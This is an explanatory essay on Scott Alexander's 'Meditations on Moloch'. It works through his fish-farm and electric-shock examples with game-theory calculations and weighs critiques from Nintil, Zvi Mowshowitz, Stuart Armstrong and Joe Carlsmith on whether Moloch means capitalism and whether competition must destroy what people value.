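# Scott Alexander's "Misperceptions on Moloch" and what Moloch does not mean

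## What does Scott Alexander mean by Moloch?

Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" is a long essay about why people keep up arrangements that none of them likes. Alexander, an American psychiatrist, published it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on July 30, 2014. He uses the name of Moloch, a god to whom people in the Hebrew Bible sacrifice children, for the incentives that lead competitors to outcomes none of them wants. Later that year he published a second post on the blog, "Misperceptions on Moloch", to answer readers who had taken Moloch to mean simply capitalism.

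### The poem and the question

Alexander took Moloch from the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", which Ginsberg wrote in 1955. It opens by asking what "sphinx of cement and aluminum" bashed open people's skulls and ate their brains and imagination. Ginsberg's repeated answer is Moloch, whom he identifies with ashcans, unobtainable dollars, prisons and stunned governments, and describes as having a mind of pure machinery and fingers that are ten armies. Alexander was impressed that Ginsberg had given a whole civilisation a single body, so that a reader can almost see Moloch, with skyscraper windows for eyes.

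Alexander takes from this the old question of what fills Earth with prisons, smokestacks and asylums when it could be fair. He illustrates it with a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, the scripture of a parody religion. A man complains to the goddess that everyone is hurting everyone else. She asks what is wrong with that if it's what they want to do. He answers that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she replies, "Oh. Well, then stop."

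Her advice to stop is sound, but nobody can use it. She gives it to everybody, and each person would have to stop alone, among others who had not stopped yet. Alexander therefore asks, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" Ginsberg answers that Moloch does. Alexander doesn't think this answer is correct, and remarks that nobody literally blames an ancient Carthaginian demon, but he thinks it is powerful because talking about the system as if it were an agent shows how far it is from being one. An agent would have a goal, would have chosen it at some point, and might be talked out of it. None of this is true of the system, because nobody chose the result. It came about as people responded, mostly sensibly, to what other people were doing.

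Alexander also makes the point with a river instead of a demon, in a passage quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a blogger's annotated excerpts from the essay. He argues that just as one can predict where a river will run across dry land by assuming that water obeys gravity, one can predict what a society's institutions will become by assuming that people obey incentives. Nobody planned the river's course for beauty or for boats. The river is probably less misleading than the demon, because a demon has a will and readers can easily start to think that somebody intended the outcome.

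### How the trap closes

Alexander uses the poetic name "Moloch" for a fairly exact claim about competition. Several rivals compete for X, and one of them pulls ahead by giving up something they all value in order to get more X. The others must now make the same sacrifice or lose, and in the hardest competitions the losers disappear altogether. Once they have all made it, each stands roughly where he started relative to the others, but all of them are worse off in absolute terms because they have lost what they gave up. Then somebody finds the next thing to give up. The discussion forum LessWrong defines "Moloch" in its index by quoting Alexander's statement of this principle.

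Moontower Meta adds the example of a public school system that moved the start of its year from late August to early August. The change can raise scores even without more teaching over the year, because pupils have had more of it by the time they sit the standardised tests. Here X is the test score, and what is given up is August, when many parents take their holidays. The blogger expects every school to copy the change eventually. The schools would then return to their old order in the rankings, and families would have lost the month.

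Several overlapping but distinct terms describe such situations. In a *multipolar trap*, several independent actors each do what is best for themselves, and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. ("Multipolar" only means that there are several decision-makers.) A *race to the bottom* is a multipolar trap in which rivals give up a standard or value step by step to keep up with one another, as the schools do with August. *Coordination failure* is the broadest term, and means that a group fails to reach an outcome all its members would prefer because they cannot act together or hold one another to an agreement.

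The *prisoner's dilemma* is narrower and comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the usual example, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, whether or not his partner does, so both testify and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. The defining feature is that each player gains by defecting *whatever the others do*, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. In a November 2023 conversation on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the former poker professional Liv Boeree described Moloch as usually acting on a prisoner's dilemma with many players. That description fits only one of Alexander's two best-known illustrations.

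### A thousand fish farms

It fits only one of them, a story about a lake that Alexander took from an earlier text he wrote against libertarianism. In the Moloch essay he adds that the more he thinks about it, the more this story seems to him the core of his objection to libertarianism.

A thousand competing companies each own one fish farm on the lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. With a thousand farms polluting, each loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing. Then someone invents a filter that removes all of a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. Every farm installs it and earns $700 a month.

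If *d* farms run without a filter, every farm loses *d* dollars to dirty water. A farm without a filter then earns 1,000 − *d* dollars, and a farm with one earns 700 − *d* dollars because it also pays for the filter.

| Farms without a filter (*d*) | A filtering farm earns | An unfiltered farm earns | The whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
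| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Suppose that *d* farms have already switched off their filters, and consider another farmer, whom Alexander calls Steve. If Steve keeps his filter on, he earns 700 − *d*. If he switches it off, the number of polluters rises to *d* + 1 and he earns 1,000 − (*d* + 1), or 999 − *d*. He gains $299 by switching it off, because he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution. This gain is the same however many of his neighbours pollute, which is the mark of a prisoner's dilemma. But each of the other 999 farms loses $1, so his decision leaves the farms as a whole $700 poorer. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it an *externality*.

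The others see Steve's $999 and follow him. Polluters come out ahead until the three-hundredth filter goes off, when they earn $700, the same as everyone earned at the start. After that, even they are worse off than if nobody had begun. At four hundred, Steve is down to $600 and wants to talk about a pact. Past seven hundred, the farmers who still filter lose money every month, so a man who kept his filter on out of principle would eventually go bankrupt. Once everyone pollutes, a farmer who reconnects his filter alone earns 700 − 999, a loss of $299. The lake without filters is therefore an *equilibrium*, a state in which no single actor can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and it is the only equilibrium this lake has.

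Everyone signs Steve's pact except a man called Mike, who then earns $999 while the signatories earn $699. Before long the signatories start disconnecting their filters too. All of them understood the problem and nearly all had promised to solve it, but the promise did not remove the $299 each could gain by disconnecting.

A fine of more than $299 a month for running without a filter makes switching the filter off a loss for each farm, whatever the others do. The fine can be much smaller than the $999 of damage it prevents, but if inspectors catch only one offender in ten, it has to exceed $2,990. If the fine works, nobody pays it, and each farm earns $700 minus its contribution to the inspectors' wages. Farmers who care only about money have good reason to vote for the fine, because without it they earn nothing from the lake.

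Greed alone doesn't explain what happens in the story. Suppose one company bought 301 of the farms. Switching off one filter would still save it $300, but the waste would now cost it $301 across its own farms, so it would keep every filter running without a law or a pact. The new owner would be as greedy as the old ones, but it would bear more of the damage from switching off a filter.

Kindness would also work, but the lake example requires a good deal of it. Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* accuses Alexander of assuming that people are completely selfish, and suggests that making them 95 per cent selfish might be nearly all it takes. Read literally, this means a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents of his own, which isn't enough here. Turning off his filter would gain him $299, while the $999 of harm to his neighbours would weigh on him as only about $50. He would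 have to value their dollars at about thirty cents each before he left the filter on. That threshold depends on the example's invented prices, and would be lower if the filter were cheaper or the fish polluted more.

### The country of electric shocks

Alexander's other illustration, which comes earlier in the essay, develops an idea he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had mentioned in passing the possibility of a dystopia without a dictator. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. The first is that everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. The second is that if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, everyone else must unite to kill that person. The second rule also applies to itself, so anyone who refuses to join in a killing must be killed too. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the rules but obeys them because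 they expect everyone else to obey. The wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, retells the story as an example of an "undesired dystopia".

This looks like a more violent version of the lake, and Alexander moves from one to the other as though they were the same sort of thing. Both are coordination failures, in which no single person can improve matters by acting alone and everybody would prefer a different outcome that the group could plainly reach. But nobody in the shock country is competing for any X, and nobody got ahead by being the first to take the shocks, so the general principle doesn't really describe it.

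It also isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because whether a citizen should obey depends on what he expects the others to do. If they will kill him for refusing, he is better off accepting eight hours of pain, but if they won't, he has no reason to touch the electrodes. The country therefore has two equilibria, one in which everyone takes the shocks and one in which nobody does, and it happens to be stuck in the bad one.

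Suppose every citizen came to believe, on the same morning, that nobody would enforce the rules that day. They would all stop. Nobody would want to restart the next morning, because they would be hurting themselves for nothing, and anyone who tried to organise a killing would find no one to help him and no one he feared disappointing. The new state would sustain itself without police or fines. To get there, enough people must change what they expect of one another at the same time, since anyone who stops a day early dies. Alexander's remedy from above, that "everyone agrees to stop doing this at once", is all this country needs. The farmers on the lake tried roughly the same thing, but it lasted only until they noticed Mike's higher profits.

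Nintil suggests a way for the citizens to abandon the rules. A man at dinner alone with his family says that the system is nonsense. The rules require his family to kill him, but they agree with him, and relatives don't expect each other to carry out a killing. Each of them now knows that the others disagree with the system, and knows that they know it. They then talk to friends, one at a time, and the idea spreads until nobody follows the rules. The blogger concedes that this follows the letter of the example and not its spirit, since Alexander's two rules don't mention families or trust. The plan is also risky for whoever speaks first, and one frightened relative could end it. But it addresses the right obstacle, which is what people believe about one another.

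The same dinner would not help the lake, because the fish farmers are not hiding their opinions. Each already knows that they would all be richer if everyone used filters, and they have told each other so in writing. Even if a farmer left the dinner trusting all his neighbours to keep filtering, he would still gain $299 a month by switching off his own filter. A fine would stop him, but only as long as someone kept collecting it.

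## Is Moloch another name for capitalism?

A fine on polluting farms is ordinary economic regulation, so a reader of the lake example might reasonably suspect that Moloch is just another name for the profit motive. An anonymous reader's note titled *Moloch* calls it "the personification of Capitalism" and compares it to a passage from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which everyone who works in a bank hates what the bank does, and the bank does it anyway. The comparison is a good one, because Steinbeck's bank employees work under capitalism and are in much the same position as the fish farmers.

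Near the start of "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander wrote that capitalism is "even a big piece" of Moloch but doesn't quite fit. He was answering commentators on Ginsberg's poem, and he substituted "capitalism" into its lines to show that some stop making sense. It is hard to say, for instance, how capitalism's fate could be a cloud of sexless hydrogen. This is weak evidence even about the poem, since the lines about banks, oil and running money suit capitalism, and it has no bearing on the essay's fish farm example. The text of the follow-up, "Misperceptions on Moloch", does not turn up in searches, so the case against equating Moloch with capitalism has to rest on the examples in the first essay.

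### Traps without a market

Alexander gives fourteen examples. He thinks competition in the first ten is so intense that anyone who keeps the sacrificed value drops out. In the last four, an outside force, usually social stigma, stops competition from going that far, but people are left with waste that none of them can stop. The table instead sorts the examples by whether each would still work in a world without private firms or anything for sale.

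| Example | What the rivals want | What they lose | Possible without markets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A lighter sentence | The short sentence both could have had | Yes |
| Dollar auction | A dollar bill | Much more than a dollar | Yes, as a game for tokens |
| Fish farms | Profit | Clean water | Not as Alexander tells it |
| Rats on an island | Food and surviving young | Art and leisure | Yes |
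| Sweatshops | Customers | Decent pay and conditions | No |
| Two-income households | Houses near good schools | Time with children, financial security | No |
| Agriculture | Survival against other tribes | The easier life of hunter-gatherers | Yes |
| Arms races | Military security | Money for health, schools and roads | Yes |
| Cancer | More copies of one's own cell line | The body they all live in | Yes |
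| Tax competition between governments | Business and jobs | Tax revenue and regulation | No |
| Education | Prestigious degrees | Years of study for the name of a college | Partly |
| Science | Striking results | Reliable statistics | Yes |
| Corporate welfare | Campaign donations | About $100 billion of public money a year | No |
| The US Congress | Re-election | The interest of the whole country | Yes |

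Eight of the fourteen examples need no market, five do, and education falls in between. Employers who hire by the name of the college are part of a labour market, but a state that staffed its ministries the same way would have the same problem. Even the fish farms may not belong among the five, since a thousand villages that ate their own fish and had to maintain their own filters could ruin the lake just as well.

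Cancer is the example furthest from capitalism, because cells don't own or want anything. A cell that puts its resources into copying itself outgrows the cells that work for the body, and its descendants spread until the body dies and they die with it. Cancer cells sometimes outgrow one another in the same way, which slows the tumour's growth.

Alexander's example of the rats comes close to capitalism. He imagines a few rats arriving on an island full of food, where they lounge about and make great art. Their descendants multiply until there are ten thousand, which is all the island can feed. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, until no artists are left. A sect that has only two young per couple to relieve the crowding is outnumbered and disappears. The same happens to a sect that rations the island's nuts.

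People were in similar positions before capitalism existed. Farming, for example, displaced hunting and gathering thousands of years earlier. Alexander argues that farming peoples outcompeted the others even if their lives were worse, and he cites Jared Diamond's description of agriculture as the worst mistake in human history. Nintil objects that this is an example of ignorance, because early farmers did not know how diet works and could have eaten better and fought less. Ignorance may well explain why farmers were unhealthy, but it doesn't fully explain why farming spread, because a tribe with perfect knowledge of nutrition would still have had to live beside farmers who outnumbered it.

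Arms races are probably the best example of Moloch outside capitalism, because they are real and recent. Alexander says large countries spend between 5 and 30 per cent of their budgets on defence, much of it on missiles that sit unused in silos, because a country that disarms alone risks invasion. The Soviet Union, which had abolished nearly all private industry, ran an arms race against the United States for about forty years.

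One such case refutes the claim that Moloch and capitalism are the same thing. It also means that abolishing capitalism would not by itself abolish the traps. Officials in a state without private firms would still compete for posts and prestige, and Alexander thinks governments fall into traps of their own for this reason. His example is Congress. Only 9 per cent of Americans approved of it when he wrote, but 62 per cent of those who knew who represented them approved of that person. Each member benefits from pleasing one district at the expense of the rest.

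The list doesn't show how much of Moloch is capitalism today. Alexander picked the examples to illustrate a pattern, and the count of eight to five doesn't measure how much harm each kind does. The eight include a parlour game and an island of imaginary rats, while the five include how a great many people earn their living and find somewhere to live. Someone could accept every row of the table and still hold that capitalism is now the largest source of such traps, because it organises so much of the world's work as a competition in which the losers go bankrupt. That view is compatible with Alexander's "big piece", and he doesn't say how big the piece is.

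Overcoming Bias' *Earth*, a blog post that discusses Alexander's essay, takes Moloch to be competition in general, or "at least the bad sort". That reading fits the list much better than capitalism does, since cells, tribes, states and legislators all compete, but it leaves out the country of electric shocks, where nobody is competing.

### Who gains from a sweatshop

Someone on the left could accept all of this and still object that the word "Moloch" can blur the difference between a multipolar trap and exploitation. In a multipolar trap, all the competitors end up worse off, as the fish farmers do when they go broke together. In exploitation, one side gains *because* the other loses, so it has a reason to keep things as they are. People who call both of these Moloch may mistake a conflict of interest for a shared misfortune and stop asking who receives the money.

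The worry has some basis in how people have read the essay. One reader on the EA Forum praised Alexander for changing how they saw the world and concluded that much of what is wrong with it "is the fault of no one". Alexander comes close to saying this himself when he writes that Moloch sets business practices and that "no one else has any choice in the matter".

Alexander's example is a capitalist in a cutthroat industry who runs a sweatshop and sells the clothes at a minimal profit. He might like to pay his workers more, but then he would have to raise his prices, lose his customers to cheaper rivals, and go bankrupt. Many of his rivals may be nice people who also want to pay more, but none of them can without an ironclad guarantee that the others won't undercut him. Told this way, the sweatshop example has the same structure as the lake example, with higher wages in place of clean water.

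Nintil notices that the story depends on what the owners want. Real sweatshop owners, Nintil says, don't seem to care that much about their workers, so low wages are "an outcome of their preferences" and not a coordination problem. The blogger defends markets and is no ally of the left, but this claim supplies the left with its best premise. The owners also don't disclose what they know about their buildings' safety. Such owners would have no use for the ironclad guarantee that Alexander's capitalist needs, and wages would stay the same if they got it.

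Better coordination among owners might even lower wages. Owners who can make binding commitments can agree not to compete for workers, and each of them gains if they all keep the agreement. In a case like this, it makes little sense to ask whether "people" are coordinating well without specifying which people we mean.

Nintil's conclusion is much milder. The blogger argues that sweatshop wages are low but rising, and higher than what the other jobs open to the workers pay. The blogger would also require owners to tell new employees about the risks. However, a worker can be better off in a sweatshop than on a farm and still receive a small share of what the sweatshop earns. The comparison with other jobs is a reason not to close the factory, but we can't tell from it whether the owner could pay more.

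One decent reply in Alexander's defense is that his theory predicts indifference among the surviving owners, so pointing to it doesn't refute him. Suppose half the owners in the industry had started out generous, and the generous ones had all gone bankrupt. A visitor would now find only owners who don't care about wages, and would wrongly conclude that wages are low because the owners are callous.

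We could test the two explanations by putting a generous person in charge of a single factory. If she raises wages and has to close, the market was setting the wage, but if she stays open with a smaller profit, the previous owner chose to pay less. The result depends largely on how much profit there is to give up. Alexander assumes there is almost none, and his account is quite strong where that is true. An owner who makes a comfortable profit does have a choice. Neither Alexander nor Nintil gives profit figures for real garment makers, so their dispute remains unresolved.

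The owners' political activity is also evidence. An owner who wants to pay more but can't because of his rivals should welcome a minimum wage that binds them all, as the fish farmers should welcome a fine. If he lobbies against it, he probably isn't in the position Alexander describes, unless his rivals are abroad, where the law wouldn't reach them.

None of this requires capitalists to be greedy or kind. Alexander says his argument is different from "capitalists are greedy", and adds that Marx seems to have understood this very well, though he admits he knows very little about Marx. A Marxist could agree that competition constrains what an individual capitalist can do, but would disagree about why workers have to take the job, answering that the owners have a factory and the workers don't. The lake example has no such division, because everybody on the lake owns a farm.

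The objection also overstates the contrast between a trap and exploitation, because someone outside a trap can profit from it. The prisoner's dilemma is bad for both prisoners but good for the police, who designed the offer and get two confessions. The dollar auction shows this more plainly. The highest bidder gets a dollar bill, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. A man who has bid 90 cents and been outbid at a dollar will lose 90 cents if he stops, but only ten cents if he wins with a bid of $1.10, so he bids again. His rival reasons in the same way. If they stop at $9.90 and $10, the auctioneer has collected $19.90 for a dollar, a profit of $18.90.

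Workers who compete for scarce jobs can be in the bidders' position. Each accepts slightly less than the next person to get hired, so all of them end up with lower pay and the employer keeps the difference. The employer exploits the workers through the trap they are in with each other. A union would be their version of Steve's pact, with the added difficulty that the employer has a reason to break it. So one can use Alexander's idea and still ask who benefits, but that question is easy to forget because the definition mentions only the competitors.

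### Troubles that are not traps

Plenty of suffering involves no trap. In *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue between two friends, Carl and Allen, Carl blames most of the world's suffering on a rival to Moloch. This is Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who stands for the technology that people do not yet have. When a patient has a disease that nobody can cure, no one has undercut anyone else, and a binding agreement among all the world's doctors would not by itself cure the patient.

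Carl also wants to get rid of Moloch by the same argument that gets rid of Mot. Allen protests that being without technology is the normal state of things, which people have to work hard to escape, and that no force is holding technology back. Carl agrees, and replies that the same is true of coordination. People have had to invent ways of working together, and he ranks the limited liability company, which protects investors from losing more than they put in, with the steam engine. He calls the phrase "we could just agree" a seductive appeal to magic, because real agreements take years of building trust, balancing interests and fixing whatever goes wrong. He would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop using it to explain why the world is one way rather than another.

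This is a strong argument against using Moloch for every failure to cooperate. If the word means only that people failed to cooperate, it explains their troubles about as well as "lack of medicine" explains an illness. The argument is weaker against Alexander's narrower principle. The fish farmers had clean water and working filters, and they lost both through steps that anyone could predict from the prices, so it is reasonable to want a name for what pushed them there.

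A commenter on the dialogue replies that coordination failures tend to cause technological ones, because what a society invents depends on how it directs its money and effort. That is surely true of many inventions, but not every missing cure is a coordination failure, since some problems would be hard even for a perfectly united society.

Carl also disagrees with Alexander about Las Vegas, where Alexander says he had something close to a mystical experience. Looking down from a tall building at night, Alexander thought it glorious that people could create such a place and shameful that they did. He explains the city by a quirk in the brain's reward system, a patchwork of gambling laws, and developers who could get slightly richer by building there. Carl thinks the same sight could equally inspire admiration, because thousands of employees go to work every day and do more than the minimum,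 and because a country that bans casinos almost everywhere has left room for one major city that allows them.

Las Vegas is an odd example of Moloch. It fits the reading of Moloch as capitalism better than almost anything else in the list of fourteen, but fits the definition of a trap rather badly. Competition among casinos may explain the replica of ancient Rome, but the casinos win in the basic transaction, taking money that gamblers lose because of a weakness in how people judge risk.

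Other readers suspected early on that Alexander was using one name for several things. They argued about it in the comments on *Moloch*, an August 2014 post by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One noted that Alexander's essay didn't use the word "externalities". Another answered that the idea was broader than that, and that one of Alexander's examples is really about information. In that example, coffee growers use a pesticide that makes their customers sick, and the customers don't know. In one reply, a commenter doubted that a single concept was involved.

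Another commenter pointed out that the economist Robert Frank had already named the central pattern a "positional arms race", in which rivals spend money to improve their rank and their spending cancels out. Frank applied the term to universities, which bid against one another for whatever might raise them in the rankings. The term fits the two-income households well, but not the coffee drinkers, who aren't competing with anyone.

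The differences matter because each problem needs a different remedy. A fine works on the lake because each farm's waste harms its neighbours and an inspector can see who has switched off a filter. The coffee drinkers first need a laboratory test or an honest label, since nobody can fine a grower for a poison that nobody knows about. Better information doesn't help much when companies can control what other people are allowed to find out. One commenter cites the American food industry, which successfully lobbied for laws to stop animal rights activists from filming how it treats its animals. Companies can also afford far more lawyers than a blogger or a struggling newspaper.

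Another reader replied that those laws are examples of coordination. The food companies acted together on a common interest and obtained a rule that the state would enforce, whereas the fish farmers never got state enforcement for their pact. The companies' customers had no part in the agreement and know less about what they eat because of it.

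## Does competition always destroy what people value?

In "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander writes that competitors keep sacrificing what they value "until all other values that can be traded off have been". He applies this principle in full only where competition is so intense that anyone who refuses the sacrifice drops out. Its general wording invites a broader reading, and some readers come away believing that competition must eventually ruin everything worth having. Alexander also asks why life so often gets better instead of worse, and names four things that limit these sacrifices.

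### What holds the trap back

Spare resources can keep competition from destroying what people value. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, so for a while it doesn't matter which of them feeds most efficiently. In the same way, a rat that paints and a rat that only scrounges can both live on a half-empty island. Alexander thinks people today are living off a similar surplus, in a period he calls "the dream time", after the economist Robin Hanson. It lasts until the population has grown to match the food supply.

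Physical limits make cruelty unprofitable past a certain point. A slave owner who denied his slaves food or sleep would soon get less work out of them. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient owners often paid their slaves wages or let them buy their freedom because this was more profitable, and that slavery in the American South was an inefficient exception. Nintil counters with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued that Southern slavery was efficient. If Fogel is right, physical limits allow far more cruelty than Alexander suggests.

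Competition also protects some values because rivals compete to satisfy them. A coffee grower in Ethiopia has to keep the coffee good enough that Americans will buy it and wages high enough that Ethiopians will pick it. This protects people only while the grower needs them. If a baby boom leaves five workers for every job, he can pay them less. Politicians similarly need voters, but Alexander thinks this also keeps them from shortening prison terms, because voters would blame them for any crime a released prisoner committed.

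The last restraint is coordination, which Alexander reduces to agreements plus a way of enforcing them. A state coordinates through laws and police, but students can also do it by agreeing not to cheat and shunning those who do. He calls coordination the one good reason for hope and the other three restraints bad reasons, apparently because he expects technology to erode them. Coordination can fail too, since the institutions that enforce agreements face traps of their own.

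Alexander expects competition to destroy what people value in the long run, "absent an extraordinary effort" to prevent it. He doesn't expect this to happen in every market next year.

### The same farmers, month after month

Nintil thinks even this is too gloomy. The blogger argues that most real dilemmas recur among the same people, who can reward and punish one another. Most people also care somewhat about others, and they talk, so they develop norms and sign agreements. Nintil cites a 2013 paper by Khadjavi and Lange as evidence that actual prisoners often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

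The lake is a good test of the point about repetition. In *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of the older text that introduced the fish farms, Alexander wrote that a self-interested person "never has any incentive to use a filter". That is true if the farms operate for a single month.

Suppose instead that they operate indefinitely, and that each farmer keeps his filter on as long as everybody else does but switches it off for good as soon as anybody defects. Let δ (delta) be the weight a farmer gives next month's profit relative to this month's, so that with δ = 0.9 he values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. If he keeps his filter on, he earns $700 every month, which is worth

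700 + 700δ + 700δ² + … = 700/(1 − δ).

If he switches it off, he earns $999 once. From the next month the whole lake is unfiltered, and he earns nothing. Keeping the filter on therefore pays when

700/(1 − δ) ≥ 999, or δ ≥ 299/999, which is about 0.30.

This is a very low bar, since a farmer would cheat only if he valued next month's dollar at less than 30 cents, and a business that discounted the future that heavily would hardly invest in feeding its fish. The threat is also fairly believable, because the lake without filters is an equilibrium in which no farmer gains by restarting his filter alone. Alexander's "never" is wrong for farmers who expect to meet again, even if they are completely selfish and nobody fines them.

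But the calculation assumes that everybody sees the defection and responds, and that nobody makes a mistake. One farm's waste costs each neighbour a dollar a month out of $700, which he could easily blame on a slightly poor harvest. If the others take a year to notice, the cheat collects $999 twelve times before he loses anything, and δ has to be at least 0.90 to deter him. A patient farmer would still keep his filter on. If the others never notice, even the most patient farmer would gain by cheating.

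A few neighbours can't supply the punishment either. If *m* farms respond by switching off their filters, the cheat earns 999 − *m* dollars a month from then on, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 299/*m*. If all 999 respond, the threshold is again 0.30. If 299 or fewer do, cheating is profitable however patient the farmer is. The neighbours also have a collective reason to hesitate, since each earns $699 a month if they tolerate one cheat and nothing if they all carry out the threat. Mike, who stayed out of the pact in Alexander's story, could reasonably bet that they would tolerate him, and the next farmer could then make the same bet.

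Mistakes do the most damage. Suppose each of the thousand filters has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in any month, and nobody can tell a breakdown from cheating. The chance that at least one fails in a given month is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so permanent retaliation would probably wreck the lake within two months.

Under a gentler rule, everyone would pollute for one month after a defection and then start filtering again. If filters never broke, this would deter any farmer whose δ was above 0.43 (299/700). With breakdowns it deters nobody, because there is a 63 per cent chance of a polluted month even if no one cheats. Cheating therefore adds at most 37 percentage points to the chance of losing $700, an expected loss of about $258, which is less than the $299 gained. Farmers who could inspect one another's filters would avoid most of this problem, because they could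 forgive breakdowns and punish only cheating.

Inspection is harder for fishing crews at sea. Alexander answers the idea that the farmers would keep a voluntary pact by citing the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada. The crews had heard the warnings, but each kept fishing because its competitors would have taken whatever it left. He adds that many other fisheries have collapsed in the same way, though he doesn't count those where voluntary restraint worked. A commenter on Nintil's post discusses a more hopeful case, Port Lameron Harbour, where local fishers treat eleven miles of coast as their own and actively defend it against outsiders. The commenter calls this defense coercion.

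Nintil's solution for the lake is a contract that binds nobody until all thousand farmers have signed it, after which a court fines anyone who breaks it. This improves on Steve's pact because a farmer who refuses to sign can no longer earn $999 from his neighbours' restraint. His neighbours aren't bound until he signs, and he earns nothing until then. But the contract needs every signature, so the last farmer to sign can demand payment from all the others. Nintil acknowledges this problem and leaves it to the courts.

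The need for a court brings Nintil's position closer to Alexander's. Alexander wrote that people who set up a private town with rules, dues and penalties are "just reinventing the concept of government". Nintil distinguishes government, which is large and unchallengeable, from governance, which can be small and specific. That distinction is important to an argument about libertarianism but matters little to one about Moloch, because both writers rely on agreements and enforcement.

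### Despair and perfect competition

Alexander's readers are often more pessimistic than he is. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) attributes this to their belief that a competitor must make any sacrifice that makes it stronger, because otherwise a rival will make it and win. Mowshowitz replies that they are assuming something close to perfect competition.

In his next post, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz lists the conditions for perfect competition: many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, complete information, no transport costs and no restrictions on trade. Under those conditions, the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and a producer has no resources left for anything except staying in business. He agrees with Alexander that this would destroy everything but the thing the rivals compete over. Since much of value clearly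 remains, he concludes that competition is imperfect. When he searched for a real example of perfect competition, the top result was farmers' markets, which he had already chosen as an example of highly imperfect competition.

He does think some markets are worse than perfectly competitive ones, because firms can't easily leave. Ride-hailing companies and, at times, airlines paid to enter in the hope of later profits, but too many made the same calculation.

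Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that most have turned out better than a pessimist would predict. Poison doesn't keep getting into the coffee. Employers often pay more than the minimum wage, and local governments pass many rules that businesses dislike. Scientists have worked together to challenge their own bad statistics. The United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on defence.

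These one-line observations include no figures, and some are weak. He notes that foragers never fully died out, but farmers still took over most of the world. America's allies may spend little on arms because America protects them, in which case their small budgets depend on America's large one. Nintil has firmer evidence on competition between governments, citing a 2001 study by Wheeler against a race to the bottom in air pollution. Nintil also cites a 2013 paper by Olney as evidence that some countries do compete by weakening employment protection.

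Mowshowitz argues well against the view that everything must soon become terrible. His argument is weaker against Alexander, who had already explained why things are not terrible yet, and Mowshowitz calls hope the most important part of the essay. But he is right that Alexander went too far in saying that the coffee growers with the toxic pesticide would "of course" sacrifice their customers. In a perfectly competitive market they would have to, but a real grower with some profit to spare could refuse.

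Mowshowitz also doubts that a society could last if competition left people with nothing to spare. In *Perfect Competition*, he argues that such people stop raising children, maintaining infrastructure and defending norms, until a new shock brings down the social order and things start again. People would still suffer in the collapse, but his argument gives a reason to doubt that the misery would be permanent. He allows that in the very long run, with sufficiently advanced technology, such shocks might stop and the pessimists might be right.

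Stuart Armstrong had raised a more basic doubt in his August 2014 post, that optimisation, meaning sustained pressure towards some goal, need not destroy everything else people value. His example is an election. If a party can win on appearance alone, competition will remove the substance from its campaign. But if it needs both appearance and substance to win over different groups of voters, even a completely cynical campaign manager will keep some substance.

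One commenter objected that in an intense competition, anything spent on other goals makes a competitor more likely to lose. That is true, but in Armstrong's example the substance helps the party win. A harder objection from the discussion is that a society that leaves its members some comfort might be overrun by one that doesn't, even if every party and company inside it has good reason to behave well. Someone replied tentatively that a ruthlessly efficient society would also have to be highly coordinated, which might push it in other directions.

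Armstrong's point applies to a claim Alexander did make, though Alexander's wording allows for it. Alexander wrote that competitors give up every value that *can* be traded off, and a party that needs some substance to win can't trade all of it away. The two disagree about how much of what people value this limit is likely to preserve.

### Rivals who want the race

Most of these replies assume that the competitors dislike the outcome they are heading toward. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks what happens when one of them doesn't. He considers the very long run, after machines can do all human work, and separates several problems that people tend to treat as one.

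Carlsmith thinks human workers will be unable to keep up with machines, but he doesn't think this settles what happens to human values. Parents can hire a guard to protect their children, and the guard's work then serves the parents' values. Machines might likewise serve human values. Making them do so may be hard, and this is the problem of technical AI alignment. Carlsmith sets it aside to ask what problems would remain if engineers solved it. He finds two, and complains that Alexander's essay doesn't distinguish them adequately.

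Carlsmith uses the term "negative-sum dynamics" for multipolar traps, such as an arms race or Alexander's lake. Everyone involved wants a way out, so they can at least try to negotiate one, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help them.

The harder problem arises when good values put their holder at a disadvantage even without such a trap. Carlsmith calls this a failure of the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is roughly that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to get ahead. It holds, for example, when a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competes with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both need resources first, so they can behave identically until the end, when one produces happiness and the other paperclips.

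Carlsmith then imagines "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to get to the next one slightly sooner. The utilitarian can't copy them without destroying the resources she wanted to use, and the burning would be a waste even by the paperclip machine's goals. She can't offer the locusts a deal to slow down either, because racing is what they want.

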